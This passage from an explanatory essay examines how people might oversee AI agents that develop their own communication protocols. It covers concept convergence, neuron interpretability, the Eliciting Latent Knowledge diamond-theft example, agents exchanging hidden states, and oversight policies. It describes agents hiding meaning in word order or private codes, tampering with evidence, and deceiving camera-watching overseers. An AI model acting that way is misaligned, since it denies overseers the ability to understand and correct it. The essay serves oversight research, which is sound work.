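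For the seven concepts, the researchers knew what they wanted each word to mean and could check the result. If a protocol contained an unknown concept, someone would first have to collect examples of it, perhaps by grouping situations that produce the same message. A new word would then let people refer to the concept and ask a model for more of it, but they would still have to learn when it applies.

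### Will machines converge on our concepts?

The more the agents' concepts differ from ours, the more often an overseer will need new words. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2021 that the differences may be small. Most details of a physical system have no effect far away. To predict how hard a gas pushes on the walls of its container, for example, we need its temperature and density, not the position of every molecule. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that people's everyday concepts summarize the information that matters at a distance, and that a wide range of learning systems will find the same summaries. If so, we will usually already have a word, such as "dampness", for a distinction missing from an attribute list.

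In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues claim that as AI models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even if one model learns from pictures and another from text. They suggest this happens because all the models are approximating the same underlying reality. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), they tested the claim by measuring whether models place similar items close together.

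*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, although researchers disagree on what the models are converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges part of that evidence. Similarity scores can rise simply because models are larger or researchers compare more layers, so the study corrects for this by comparing them with scores for shuffled data. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend in several measures of overall similarity then largely disappears. Larger models still agree more about which items are neighbours, but not about the distances between them.

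The correction may itself remove a real trend. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that this can happen when researchers calibrate the highest similarity found across many layers. They conclude that overall convergence is still an open question.

Even if models' representations converged completely, an overseer would still have to work out what their messages mean. If one network's representation is a rotation of another's, all neighbours and distances are the same in both, but a sender that assigned one symbol to each axis would develop a different protocol for each network. Two models may also share a concept that people lack.

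*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts are present in AlphaZero's network, although the program never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues later found other concepts in it that seem to be missing from human games. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people, since we cannot yet explain how to do things that nobody can do. That seems plausible for a system's most advanced skills, but it need not apply to most of what agents tell each other.

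### Whether single neurons have nameable jobs

Research on individual neurons in language models also bears on how foreign the models' concepts are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are understandable. Many researchers had thought for years that neurons mixed unrelated concepts, partly because of a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

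Some neurons seem to mix concepts because they develop new functions from old ones during training. For example, one that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the minimum activation that counts and on what we regard as one thing, which is again the researcher's choice.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron helps the model produce the name "John" for both the author of the fourth Gospel and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John". An overseer who described a message only by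 the situations in which the sender uses it could similarly miss its effect on the receiver.

A model may be hard to follow even when each of its neurons is easy to name. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, nevertheless concludes that we can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will activate.

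*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports a practical test in which neurons chosen partly by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. But all these language models learned from human writing, which is a reason to expect them to use concepts that people have named. That reason may not apply to agents that invent a protocol from scratch.

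### Questions that people cannot check

The Alignment Research Center describes a harder version of the translation problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The system might choose a plan in which a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine to people, but the system's internal model of the world may represent the theft.

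Suppose we train a "reporter" to read the system's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" We reward it for correct answers in cases where we know the truth. This training could produce a reporter that translates what the system's model represents, or one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people judge the situation correctly, so both get the full reward. They differ only when people misjudge the situation from the video, and those are the cases where we need the reporter.

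The problem is worse if the system's ontology, its way of dividing the world into things and properties, has no simple counterpart of "diamond". The reporter must then translate the system's concepts into ours, but our training examples only constrain that translation in cases we understand. The warehouse monitor had the same weakness because its designers tested only colour and shape.

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the correct mapping may be simple enough for training to find. The recent work on neurons offers some support for this in language models. But the Alignment Research Center wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, where the system's concepts are very different from ours. A high rate of correct answers on ordinary questions cannot rule out that case.

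### Agents that exchange hidden states

Language-model agents usually send each other text, which people can at least read. Some researchers now let agents exchange hidden states, the lists of numbers a model calculates before choosing each token. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry at most 17 bits of information. A hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, so it can carry far more.

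In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), the sender collects the hidden states from the last layer of its network as it produces a message. The receiver takes in these states in place of words, between two markers for the start and end of the message. A small trained network, the adapter, rescales the states so that the receiver can use them. *StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this training by calculating a transformation, similar to a rotation, that aligns the sender's hidden states with the receiver's input. It had the best or joint-best score in 22 of 26 combinations of model and task.

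Meaning scores are of little help here. Posdis, context independence and CBM count how often symbols occur, but when agents send hidden states as messages, the same one may never occur twice. Topographic similarity and tree reconstruction error can use distances between lists of numbers, but they still require descriptions of the situations. When agents work together on a programming problem or a scientific question, nobody has a complete list of what they might need to tell each other.

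An overseer can still test whether the messages change what the receiver does. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studies models that exchange hidden states while revising a whole answer in several passes. One of its tests divides scientific evidence between the agents and checks whether the exchange changes their answers. To learn what text would leave out, we could also have the sender write its message in words and give the receiver only that text. If the receiver then acts differently, either the text lacks something the receiver used or the receiver handles the two formats differently. Repeating the test with several wordings would help separate these explanations.

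### Three policies for an overseer

The most obvious policy is to make agents use human language, which makes messages easier to search and lets people read them without special training. StateBridge's results suggest that this may reduce performance, though the number of wins does not measure by how much. People may also know every word in a message and still not understand it. The warehouse sender could write "red circle" for a dry parcel and "circle, red" for a damp one, and two models might share a private meaning of "lack". Agents may also drift away from ordinary usage if further training rewards only success, as Zhang and colleagues' agents did with English colour names.

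The overseer can reduce this risk by having another model paraphrase every message before the receiver gets it. That would destroy the word-order code, but the receiver would then ship damp parcels until someone gave the sender an explicit word for "damp". Paraphrasing also cannot remove a private meaning if the paraphrasing model shares and preserves it.

Another policy is to let agents keep their own concepts and have people learn them. This preserves whatever advantage the concepts give, and people may learn something useful. But it takes a lot of expert time. Each grandmaster in the chess study worked on only three or four concepts, and their understanding remained partial. Further training may also change the agents' concepts, so people would have to repeat at least some of the tests. This policy makes most sense for a stable protocol with few symbols. Before anyone relies on people's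 understanding, they should have to show that they can predict the receiver's actions in new situations, not just agree on what the symbols mean.

An overseer can also ignore the messages and check only the consequences that people care about. In the warehouse, this means counting the damp parcels that reach customers and the dry ones that the receiver throws away. The method works for hidden states as well as words, without a theory of what the agents mean. But rare failures require many checks. To be 95% confident that fewer than one parcel in 1,000 goes wrong, the overseer would have to inspect about 3,000 random parcels and find no mistakes. Some harms also appear too late to reverse, and the agents may interfere with the evidence, as in the diamond example. People have to choose which consequences to check, so this method also depends on a list that may be incomplete.

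The right choice depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do. Losing a few parcels does a warehouse little harm, so its overseer can let the agents use their own code and inspect a random sample of the results. If a mistake would be irreversible, requiring paraphrased human language is safer, even though the agents will perform worse. The overseer could allow an exception for a code once people have shown that they can predict how the receiver will respond to it, including in rare situations.
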